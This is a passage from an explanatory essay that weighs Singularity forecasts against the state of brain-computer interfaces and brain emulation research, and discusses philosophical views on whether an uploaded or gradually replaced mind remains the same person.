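Wang expects the remaining gap to close soon. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes his argument that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". That may be true, but experiments can also slow research down. Lean checked Alpöge's proof in a day, whereas testing an idea for a new model can take months and many chips. Wang himself lists experimentation among the things that models still lack, and Whitfill and Wu could not rule it out as a bottleneck.

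### Can anyone still see ahead?

Vinge's Singularity is a point past which people can't foresee what happens. Recent events offer some support for the view that it has already begun. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had improved an old bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, but said it did not expect those methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later an Anthropic employee had a proof. Forecasters who follow AI closely have also moved their predicted dates by years within a few months.

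But surprise is common in fast-moving fields, and Vinge meant something much stronger, a point "where our models must be discarded". Clark quotes this description, then discusses an economic model that runs to 2030. He also told his audience that governments have a "small number of years" to act. Clark wouldn't say this much about the future if he believed it had become impenetrable.

Bostrom compares entering the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may cross the horizon without noticing. If he is right, historians might one day date the start of the Singularity to 2026, as Vinge's idea of a soft takeoff allows. The comparison makes the claim that it has already begun impossible to refute, but it doesn't support Altman and Musk either, because people who can't tell when they cross the horizon can't tell that they have crossed it.

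### Merger

Kurzweil's version is the easiest to judge. In a *Time* interview that Marcus quotes, Kurzweil described a moment when people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and become "much smarter". None of the evidence the company heads cited in 2026 concerns such a merger. Marcus expects brain interfaces to improve greatly, but thinks they may take many decades, or even centuries, to do what Kurzweil hopes.

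## How far has the joining of brains and computers got?

About a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The best devices let a paralysed person move a cursor about as fast as an able-bodied person can with a mouse. They restore lost abilities, but nobody has yet become more intelligent by using one. Kurzweil's merger would need vastly more connections, many of them carrying signals *into* the brain, and if past trends continue, engineers will not have them by 2045.

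### From electrode to cursor

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands movement, the pattern of spikes depends on which way a person is trying to move. The patterns persist after an injury or disease has cut the brain off from the muscles, and an interface turns them into action in three steps:

1. Electrodes detect spikes, and the implant counts how many arrive at each electrode in every fraction of a second.
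2. Software called a decoder estimates the intended movement from the counts.
3. A computer carries out the movement with a cursor, a keyboard or a robotic arm.

The simplest decoder is a weighted sum of the spike counts from each electrode. If one electrode records the most spikes when the user tries to move right and another when the user tries to move left, the decoder gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative one, and the total sets the cursor's sideways speed. The software finds the weights by matching the spike counts to the known direction of a moving target that the user imagines following.

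More recent decoders are neural networks, which improve with more data. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, moved a decoder from one participant to another. With 99 per cent of its weights unchanged, it outperformed the second person's existing decoder. The test involved only two people, but if the method works generally, new users will need less training.

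### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can tolerate noisy brain signals because it only has to recover a simple intention, and engineers can check its guesses against what the user was trying to do. To send a signal into the brain, an electrode passes current through the tissue and sets off many neighbouring cells at once, including cells that would not normally fire together. Engineers also need to know which pattern of activity would be meaningful to that particular brain.

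Results with artificial vision have been discouraging. In some kinds of blindness the eye's light-sensitive cells die but the nerve to the brain survives, so several companies implanted electrodes in the eye to stimulate the nerve with signals from a camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Neuralink plans an implant for blind people called Blindsight, which was awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026. Musk expects its resolution to be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

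Interfaces have had more success with touch. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which stimulating the cortex produced sensations of touch and improved control of a robotic arm. But Jiang doubts that an interface could ever install a skill. One pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone else unless it fit that person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Practice adjusts all of these together. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, which would matter more to Kurzweil.

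### Four ways to reach the neurons

The main types of interface differ in how close they get to the neurons, and the closer ones need riskier surgery.

| Type | What it detects | Channels | Surgery and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Spikes from single neurons or small groups, within milliseconds | 421 (Paradromics), 1,024 (Neuralink) | Surgeons open the skull; bleeding, infection, electrodes that move |
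| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Combined activity of many neurons, through the vessel wall | 16 (Synchron) | Doctors thread a tube through a vein; blood clots |
| Ultrasound | Blood flow, in detail down to about 0.1 mm, but 1–2 seconds late | Up to a million image points, in principle | From none to an implant under the skull; long-term effects unknown |
| Sensors on the scalp | A blurred sum of many neurons' activity, within milliseconds | Tens to hundreds | None |

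Scalp sensors are safe, but bone and skin weaken the signal. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), the start-up Aleph argues that millions of extra sensors would not remove the blur in the signal, because it comes from the way electric and magnetic fields spread. Aleph also estimates that a thousand electrodes inside the brain cover at most 0.001 per cent of it. The share would be far smaller if each electrode picked up only one neuron. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly: The Paradoxical Slowness of Human Behavior* puts the number of neurons at over 85 billion, so a thousand would be about a millionth of one per cent.

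Ultrasound could cover far more of the brain. When neurons work harder, more blood flows to them, and a sensor can measure the flow from sound waves that bounce off moving red blood cells. But blood flow responds slowly. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the delay at one to two seconds, however quickly the scanner takes pictures. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?* (2014) illustrates why speed matters with a wheelchair, which the user must be able to stop in an emergency. At walking pace, a wheelchair would travel two or three metres during a two-second delay.

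### What the human trials have found

Neuralink has the largest programme run by a company. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The trial is "pivotal", meaning that the company can use its results to apply for permission to sell the device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant remains experimental, and Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or for how long (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

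| Programme | Participants | Electrodes | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 by November 2026 | 1,024 | Over 10 bits a second with a cursor; up to 40 words a minute typing |
| Synchron | 10 by 2024 | 16 | Control of household devices through Amazon's Alexa |
| Paradromics | One brief implantation during epilepsy surgery in 2025 | 421 | Over 200 bits a second, but only in pre-clinical tests |
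| Stanford speech implant | 1, published in 2023 | 256 | 62 words a minute |
| Fudan University, Shanghai | 4 by March 2025 | In the brain and spinal cord | Paralysed people regained some control of their legs |

*Neuralink Gets Approval for Speech Restoration Chip Technology*, from Tomorrow's World Today, is the source for the Synchron and Fudan results. It also mentions a paralysed man at the University of California, San Francisco, who controlled a robotic arm for months. Paradromics says its team inserted and removed its device within ten minutes with no adverse effects, but that is far too short to show how an implant will behave over years. Synchron reported no device-related death or permanent disability among six American participants during the first year.

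The speeds in the table are not directly comparable. Printed English carries about one bit per character, since readers can guess much of what comes next. At five characters a word, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, and Neuralink's 40 words a minute is about 3. Neuralink's cursor score measures how quickly and accurately users hit targets. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the usual range for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and several participants have reached that range. The Stanford speech decoder got about one word in four wrong when it used a large vocabulary.

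Weeks after Noland Arbaugh received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain, as Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* puts the share of working electrodes at 10 to 15 per cent in Arbaugh and 39 per cent in the next participant. Neuralink then changed its methods, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the signal improved in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh.

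Neuralink also says that none of its participants has had a serious adverse event caused by the device. That term covers medical harm, not an implant that merely stops working well. Most of these figures come from the company's own posts, so there is good reason to wait for the trial's results before relying on them.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman, hopes to reach more of the brain with less surgery. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million. Sci-Tech Today's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million Investment in Sam Altman's Merge Labs* reports that Altman's company OpenAI was the largest investor and that the deal valued Merge at $850 million. Several of Merge's scientists came from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that studied ultrasound.

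Merge plans to read brain activity with ultrasound and use genetically engineered proteins to strengthen the signal. Human neurons don't make such proteins, so doctors would presumably have to deliver the genes for them, which would carry risks. Installing the hardware may also require surgery. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes sensors under the skull or behind an opening in the bone, and says that solid results are realistically more than a decade away. Kurzweil expects people to be connecting their brains to the cloud by then.

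The human evidence so far comes from the Forest team, which used ultrasound to detect hearing-related signals in people with brain injuries. This is an early step towards reading thoughts and is still far from merging with a computer. Merge has not said which products it plans to sell.

Its competitors want to leave the skull intact. Bridge Neurotech, run by another of Forest's founders, has raised $13.5 million for a wearable device. It will license ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). In June 2026 Aleph published a picture of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the skull using sound, which it called the most detailed yet. Aleph has not yet decoded anyone's thoughts with this method.

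Ultrasound can also stimulate the brain. In one experiment that Avvenire describes, twenty minutes of stimulation reduced cravings in people with severe opioid addiction for up to 90 days. The Chinese company Gestala is starting with chronic pain, and Knutsson, in *China’s ultrasound brain tech race heats up*, mentions pilot studies in which the relief lasted up to a week. These treatments are promising, but at best the sound focuses on a spot a few millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. It is far too imprecise to send a sentence to the brain, though it may be precise enough to relieve pain.

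### Kurzweil's nanobots

Kurzweil expects people to avoid surgery. In PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he describes "robots the size of molecules" that enter the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels. The route makes sense because most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. The robots would have to reach the cortex in huge numbers, stay there safely, read from and write to neurons, and exchange data with computers outside the head.

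Researchers have demonstrated only parts of Kurzweil's idea. Synchron's device shows that electrodes can record from inside a blood vessel, but it sits in a large vein. In the closest experiment, in 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used them to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices did not record thoughts or link the brain to a computer network, and nobody has tried them in people.

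Size is a difficulty, because a device ten micrometres across could block a typical capillary. Ten billion devices one micrometre across would easily fit, with a total volume of about a hundredth of a millilitre. But each would need power, electronics and a way to communicate in a space much smaller than a blood cell, and no one has built such a device.

### When could a device record the whole neocortex?

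Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The neocortex has roughly 10¹⁰ neurons. Starting from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes in 2026, and generously counting one neuron for each, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(10¹⁰ / 1,024) ≈ 23.2

At seven years each, they would take about 163 years, until 2189. The table also gives dates for smaller targets, because an interface might not need to record every neuron.

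| Neurons recorded | Doublings needed | Date at seven years per doubling | Doubling time needed to get there by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 2096 | 23 months |
| 100 million (1 per cent) | 16.6 | 2142 | 14 months |
| 10 billion (all) | 23.2 | 2189 | 10 months |

To record the whole neocortex by 2045, engineers would have to double the number of recorded neurons every ten months, faster than the sixteen months Kurzweil gives for the price of computing. Animal experiments are ahead of human implants, but even starting from a million neurons would bring the date forward by only 70 years, to 2119.

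A trend this long is a weak guide to a new technology, and Kurzweil would answer that engineers will switch methods when the old one reaches its limits, as they did with computers. They would have to, because surgeons can't put ten billion wires into a living brain. A faster trend would need sensors that record many neurons without a wire to each. Ultrasound avoids the wires but does not distinguish individual neurons. If a million image points covered the neocortex evenly, each would average the activity of about 10,000 neurons. Safety trials would add years. All these dates are also for recording alone, whereas Kurzweil needs the devices to send signals into the brain too.

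### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect connection might not make people think much faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. They count only choices that affect the result of a task, so it matters which key a typist presses but not how hard. An expert types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second.

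Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. Some competitors solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded after studying it for a few seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, before starting on the solution. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The senses collect around a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

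Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth link, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that our minds outrun our mouths the "Musk illusion". They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. The same limit applies to learning. A person who absorbed information as fast as a champion at memorizing cards, for a hundred years without sleep, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

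The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls it contested. Zheng and Meister's list includes 39 bits a second for speech and up to 45 for reading. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) gives only 3 to 4 for the deliberate control of attention and choice. But even 50 bits a second would be far below the capacity of a computer network.

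A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the body's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second.

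Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial interest in interfaces with many channels, but he makes a good case for them. An implant may need thousands of electrodes to recover even a slow stream of words reliably, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also disagrees with Zheng and Meister's suggestion that most paralysed people could give a robot spoken commands instead. Many of them want to feel that they are moving the arm themselves, and a few words a minute can't provide that.

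Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better interfaces. Better electrodes can detect a word that someone is only considering or has decided not to say, and the device should send it only once the person has chosen it. As interfaces improve, that choice may become the slowest step.

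The limit is a bigger problem for Musk's plan than for Kurzweil's. Musk wants people to exchange thoughts with AI faster, but the slow part may be forming the thoughts. Kurzweil wants the computer to do some of the thinking, much as the brain's visual areas process huge amounts of data and pass on only a little. An artificial region that worked the same way could make someone more capable without exceeding the limit. But to feel like part of one's own mind rather than a very good assistant, it would probably have to exchange signals with a great many neurons, so Kurzweil's plan still faces the shortage of connections.

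Future trials could test the limit. Musk has promised an implant with three times the capability of the current one. If its users perform a demanding task at several hundred bits a second, Zheng and Meister are wrong. If they make fewer mistakes but get barely any faster, the limit is probably in the brain, and more electrodes won't remove it.

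## Could a mind be moved into a computer and remain the same person?

Kurzweil's merger keeps the living brain and adds to it. Brain emulation, or mind uploading, would replace the brain with a computer model of it. Researchers have not yet fully emulated even a fly, and people in the field expect a human emulation to take decades. Whether the emulation would be the person whose brain they copied is a separate question, which researchers can't settle with better microscopes.

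### From a brain to a program

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who drew on a workshop in Oxford the year before. They treat preservation as part of scanning, but it is easier to follow as a step of its own:

1. *Preserve.* Chemicals fix the tissue so that it keeps its structure, and a machine cuts it into very thin slices.
2. *Scan.* Microscopes photograph every slice in enough detail to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across.
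3. *Reconstruct.* Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and estimates how each part behaves.
4. *Simulate.* A computer runs the resulting model, with a simulated body and surroundings.

To model a brain in a computer, engineers would need a list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but they would not need to understand how it thinks. The thinking should happen when the model runs. Kurzweil's plan for 2029, by contrast, did require researchers to understand the brain's methods.

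The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that engineers can ignore everything in the brain below a certain level of detail. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy its logic and ignore the exact currents in its chips, because small differences in current don't change the result. Someone who simulates turbulent water can't ignore small eddies, because they affect large ones. Most people at the workshop guessed that the level needed for brains lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside parts of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

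### How much of a brain have researchers mapped?

A connectome is a complete map of neurons and their synapses. The fly figures below come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), and most of the others come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Neurons | What the map covers | Synapses in the map |
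|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | The whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About 10,000 |
| Fruit fly (female) | 139,255 | The whole brain | 54.5 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | 523 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | About 150 million |

In the human sample, proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

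Preservation is probably the most advanced of the four steps. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a pig's whole brain well enough for researchers to trace its connections with electron microscopes. The process kills the animal, and all the maps in the table come from dead tissue.

Reconstruction takes the most labour. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, even with help from AI, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of work.

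That rate is improving quickly, though. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, compares two estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected the project to take up to 17 years and proofreading alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay now estimates about $100 million and five years for the entire map. It attributes the change to a gel that swells tissue to twenty times its normal size so that light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software.

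The shares in the table imply that a human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a human map would cost a little under $300 billion, roughly as much as the Apollo programme in today's money. But the $100 million price of a mouse map is a projection, and nobody has yet mapped even one per cent of a mouse brain. Storage would also be difficult, because the raw images of a human brain would fill at least 2 trillion gigabytes, although Zanichelli and colleagues mention methods that can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

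### Why a map is not yet a model

Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986. Forty years later, the best simulations of its 300 or so neurons reproduce some basic behaviours but not the whole worm, because a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons and little else. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists some of what is missing, including the strength of each synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues add neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with use, which a model needs in order to learn.

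Recordings from living brains could fill some of the gaps, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The closest recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, and most used methods too slow to detect single spikes.

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said neuroscientists should not bother asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to getting both. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the same piece of its cortex. Researchers could use such data to learn to infer how neurons behave from the brain's structure, which they will have to do for human brains because they can't record all the neurons.

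The best-known simulation of a whole brain is much simpler. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues gave every neuron in the female fly's connectome the same properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. For the influence of neuron j on neuron i, they used

strength = w × Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits other cells, and w is a single constant for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. It is surprising that something so crude works at all, and it suggests that wiring determines a good deal of what a fly does.

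By March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, had joined this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon's co-founder called the system the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had not released the new link between brain and body. The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon's engineers could not trace the real motor neurons. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that they instead connected the brain's signals to movement patterns from the body model. The connections in the brain model also never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories.

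Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, would not count this as an emulation. They require an emulation to behave like the original *for the same internal reasons*, and their minimum requirements include connections that grow and change, interacting neuromodulators, and neurons with several compartments. Hobbyists went further than Eon and posted videos of a virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a virtual-reality rhythm game. The fly's creator said it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

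Computing power is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is between Kurzweil's two estimates for simulating a brain. The memory would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025. Human neurons have more connections than a mouse's, so the real figures would be higher, and moving data between the chips fast enough would be difficult. Even so, an AI company could probably obtain the hardware before neuroscientists could specify the simulation.

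The Asimov Press essay describes a human emulation as likely within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range. The two forecasts are not independent, because someone from the institute also worked on the 2025 report. Earlier optimism in this field proved wrong. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain project in 2005, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later put about €1 billion into a related project, but nobody has such a model yet.

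### Becker's objection

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, doubts that there is anything to upload. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that the brain is not a computer, and that people have long compared it with the most impressive technology of their time. Engineers keep a program separate from the machine so that the program can run on other machines. Brains evolved without any need for this separation, and a brain is also closely connected to its body.

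This is a good reply to anyone who describes the mind as software. It is less effective against Sandberg and Bostrom, who need to claim only that a computer can reproduce what the brain's parts do. Meteorologists simulate the weather without supposing that the atmosphere runs a program. An emulation could also include a simulated body. Becker's point then becomes a warning about scale separation, because the more the details of cells and hormones matter, the more researchers must measure and the less likely they are ever to do it.

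The fly is weak evidence against his view, because insects are born with much of their behaviour. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that different flies' brains have largely the same cell types and strong connections, but that the wiring varies a lot in a region flies use to learn about smells. Engineers emulating *a* fly can rely on what flies have in common, but to emulate a particular person they would have to capture what is unique to that person, much of which comes from learning.

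### The original is still in the chair

Suppose the engineers succeed, and can even scan a living brain without harming it. They scan a woman called Ada, and a computer starts to run an emulation of her that remembers her childhood and thinks it is Ada. Meanwhile, Ada gets out of the chair and goes home.

The emulation and the woman can't both be the Ada who sat down, because they would then have to be the same person as each other, and one is on a bus while the other is in a data centre. The woman seems to have the better claim, and if she learned that she had a week to live, she might not find the emulation much comfort. Every present method of scanning would destroy her brain, which would remove the competing claim. But destroying her brain doesn't change the emulation, so it is hard to see how her death could turn the emulation into her.

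Sandberg and Bostrom left this problem to philosophers. Their success criteria range from a parts list to a "personal identity emulation", which Ada could rationally care about as her own future, but they examined only the earlier ones. One of these requires an emulation to resemble the original brain more closely than any other brain and to keep most of its memories. An emulation of Ada could meet that criterion without remembering her wedding.

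### One neuron at a time

Suppose Ada refuses the scan and chooses a slower method. Tiny machines replace her neurons one by one with artificial ones that respond to every signal exactly as the originals would. At about 270 neurons a second, the process takes ten years. She goes to work throughout, and neither she nor her friends report any change. Nobody is close to being able to do this, but the case is a good test of each view of survival.

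Chalmers used a similar case in his 2010 paper, with 1 per cent of the brain replaced each month:

1. A person survives the replacement of 1 per cent of the brain by parts that work the same way.
2. If the person survives every one of the hundred months, the person survives the whole process.
3. So the person survives as an entirely artificial system.

This argument implies that Ada survives. One worry is that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap when someone removes the grains one at a time. Small changes that each seem harmless can add up to a large one, and the argument doesn't show that identity is an exception.

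Chalmers also asks what happens if the replacement takes hours instead of a hundred months, or only an instant. It seems odd for Ada's survival to depend on how fast the machines work. But an instant replacement is hardly different from a scan that destroys her brain, and the copying problem suggested that she would not survive that. Chalmers finds both arguments forceful and considers the gradual method safer.

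Thomas Hobbes raised another difficulty in the seventeenth century with the example of a ship. If sailors replace its planks one at a time, and someone saves the old planks and reassembles them, which is the original ship? Ada's machines could likewise keep her old neurons and rebuild her brain in another body. There would again be two candidates for the original Ada, and this time the artificial one would lack the original material.

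### Parfit: survival without identity

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is the wrong thing to worry about, because everything that matters in survival can be present without it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that each half is enough to sustain his memories and character. If only one operation worked, he would survive. If both work, he can't be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are two different people. But he can't reasonably regard this as death either, since the success of one operation doesn't make the other any less successful.

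Parfit argued that psychological connection is what matters. A person today remembers yesterday's experiences, carries out yesterday's intentions and keeps most of yesterday's beliefs and traits. Parfit called the connection strong if at least half as many of these links hold from one day to the next as in an ordinary life. Overlapping chains of strong connection can link an old woman to the child she barely remembers being. He did not think a normal, living brain had to cause these links.

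Ada's ten years of replacement preserve all these links, so Parfit would say that she keeps what matters. He would also say that once we know all the facts about her cells and memories, there is nothing further to know about whether the artificial woman is really Ada. He would say nearly the same about the scan, which makes his view the most favourable to uploading. But he then has to treat Ada's death a week after her scan as much less bad than it seems to her. People who believe in a soul, or in some other deep fact about who someone is, will reject his starting point.

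### Schneider: merger as a way to die

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with AI may be killing themselves. In *Artificial You* (2019) she criticises the idea, common among transhumanists, that a person is a pattern of information, because a pattern, unlike a person, can exist in two places at once. Defenders of the idea could add that the pattern must follow a continuous path through space and time, but then uploading would not preserve the person, because the data leave the brain and appear in a computer somewhere else.

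Ada's gradual replacement does follow such a path, so it is a harder case for Schneider, but she still has two concerns. Nobody knows whether artificial neurons can support consciousness, and if they can't, Ada's inner life ends at some point in those ten years with no outward sign. The merger Kurzweil describes also goes well beyond replacing neurons with equivalents. If Ada's mind grows a millionfold and loses old habits and memories, the pattern at the end may be too different to count as hers.

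People also change greatly over an ordinary life. Ada at forty has little in common with Ada at two, yet few people think that the toddler died. But a millionfold expansion within a few years would be much more abrupt than growing up. Schneider argues only that nobody can show that it is safe. That is a strong argument for waiting when the procedure can't be reversed, even without proof that it would be fatal.

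### Would the emulation understand anything?

An emulation of Ada could talk exactly like her and still have no experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use separate criteria for social role and consciousness. A program that Ada's friends mistake for her has filled her social role, but only one with conscious states like hers would be a "mind emulation".

John Searle gave the best-known reason for doubt in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People push questions in Chinese under the door, and the man matches the symbols and pushes back the ones the rules prescribe. With good enough rules, he would pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought this was true even of a program that simulated a brain,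 just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. If the man opened and closed water valves arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons, he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that makes us flinch and avoid the injury in future, whatever material the mind is made of. They reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man following the rules is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Kurzweil adds that no single neuron understands anything either, so Searle's argument would also show that human brains don't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

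The story is less persuasive given the size of the task. By the figures above, a man performing one operation a second would need at least 800 million years to work through one second of brain activity. Intuitions about a man with a book may be a poor guide to a system that performs so many operations.

In 1992 Searle also considered replacement, and thought it possible that Ada's consciousness would shrink to nothing while her body carried on as usual. She would try to say that she was going blind, but would hear her own voice calmly describe what was in front of her. Chalmers finds this very implausible. If her experience faded slowly, then halfway through she would see washed-out colours while sincerely believing them vivid, with no fault in her reasoning. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended a full inner life. He concludes that her experience would probably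 stay the same. Searle could reply that her beliefs would fade too, leaving only the sounds, so Chalmers is assuming part of what he sets out to prove.

The two men disagree less than they appear to, because Searle accepted that an artificial brain would be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a real one. Ada's artificial neurons exchange real electrical signals, whereas the neurons in an emulation are numbers in a computer's memory. So someone could consistently believe that Ada would survive the replacement of every neuron but then cease to exist when engineers copied the artificial brain into software.

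### Kurzweil's "You 2"

Kurzweil discusses the problem in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and again in his 2024 book. He imagines an exact electronic copy of the reader's brain, which he calls "You 2". While the reader is still around, You 2 is plainly someone else, so the reader should not agree to be disposed of. He then imagines replacing the brain gradually, with the reader seeming to survive every step. But the final result is the same as You 2, and it is odd that one should be the reader and the other not.

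He resolves this by appealing to continuity. The molecules in a brain are replaced all the time, but a slowly changing pattern persists, like the shape of water flowing past a rock. He concludes that Ada survives gradual replacement, while scanning her creates a new person with her memories. He admits that no experiment could settle whether an entity is conscious, but would accept that it is if it convincingly seemed so, which he calls a leap of faith.

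In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects that nanobots will be able to collect the data for a You 2 by the early 2040s and that the copy will convince people who knew the original. This tests the copy's behaviour, and a much weaker system might pass for a while. Kurzweil has already helped to build a chatbot from his late father's writings. Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar example, a language model trained on someone's diary, to show the limits of imitation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

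Kurzweil's argument from continuity also conflicts with his hope that people will back up their minds as they back up their files. If Ada dies and engineers start her backup, by his own reasoning the backup is a copy of her, a "You 2", and she has not survived. The same reasoning implies that slicing and scanning a brain, a method on which neuroscientists are making progress, would produce someone else. The method he thinks people would survive needs billions of artificial neurons working inside a living brain, and no one has a way to build or install them.

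## Would merging keep humans in control of advanced AI?

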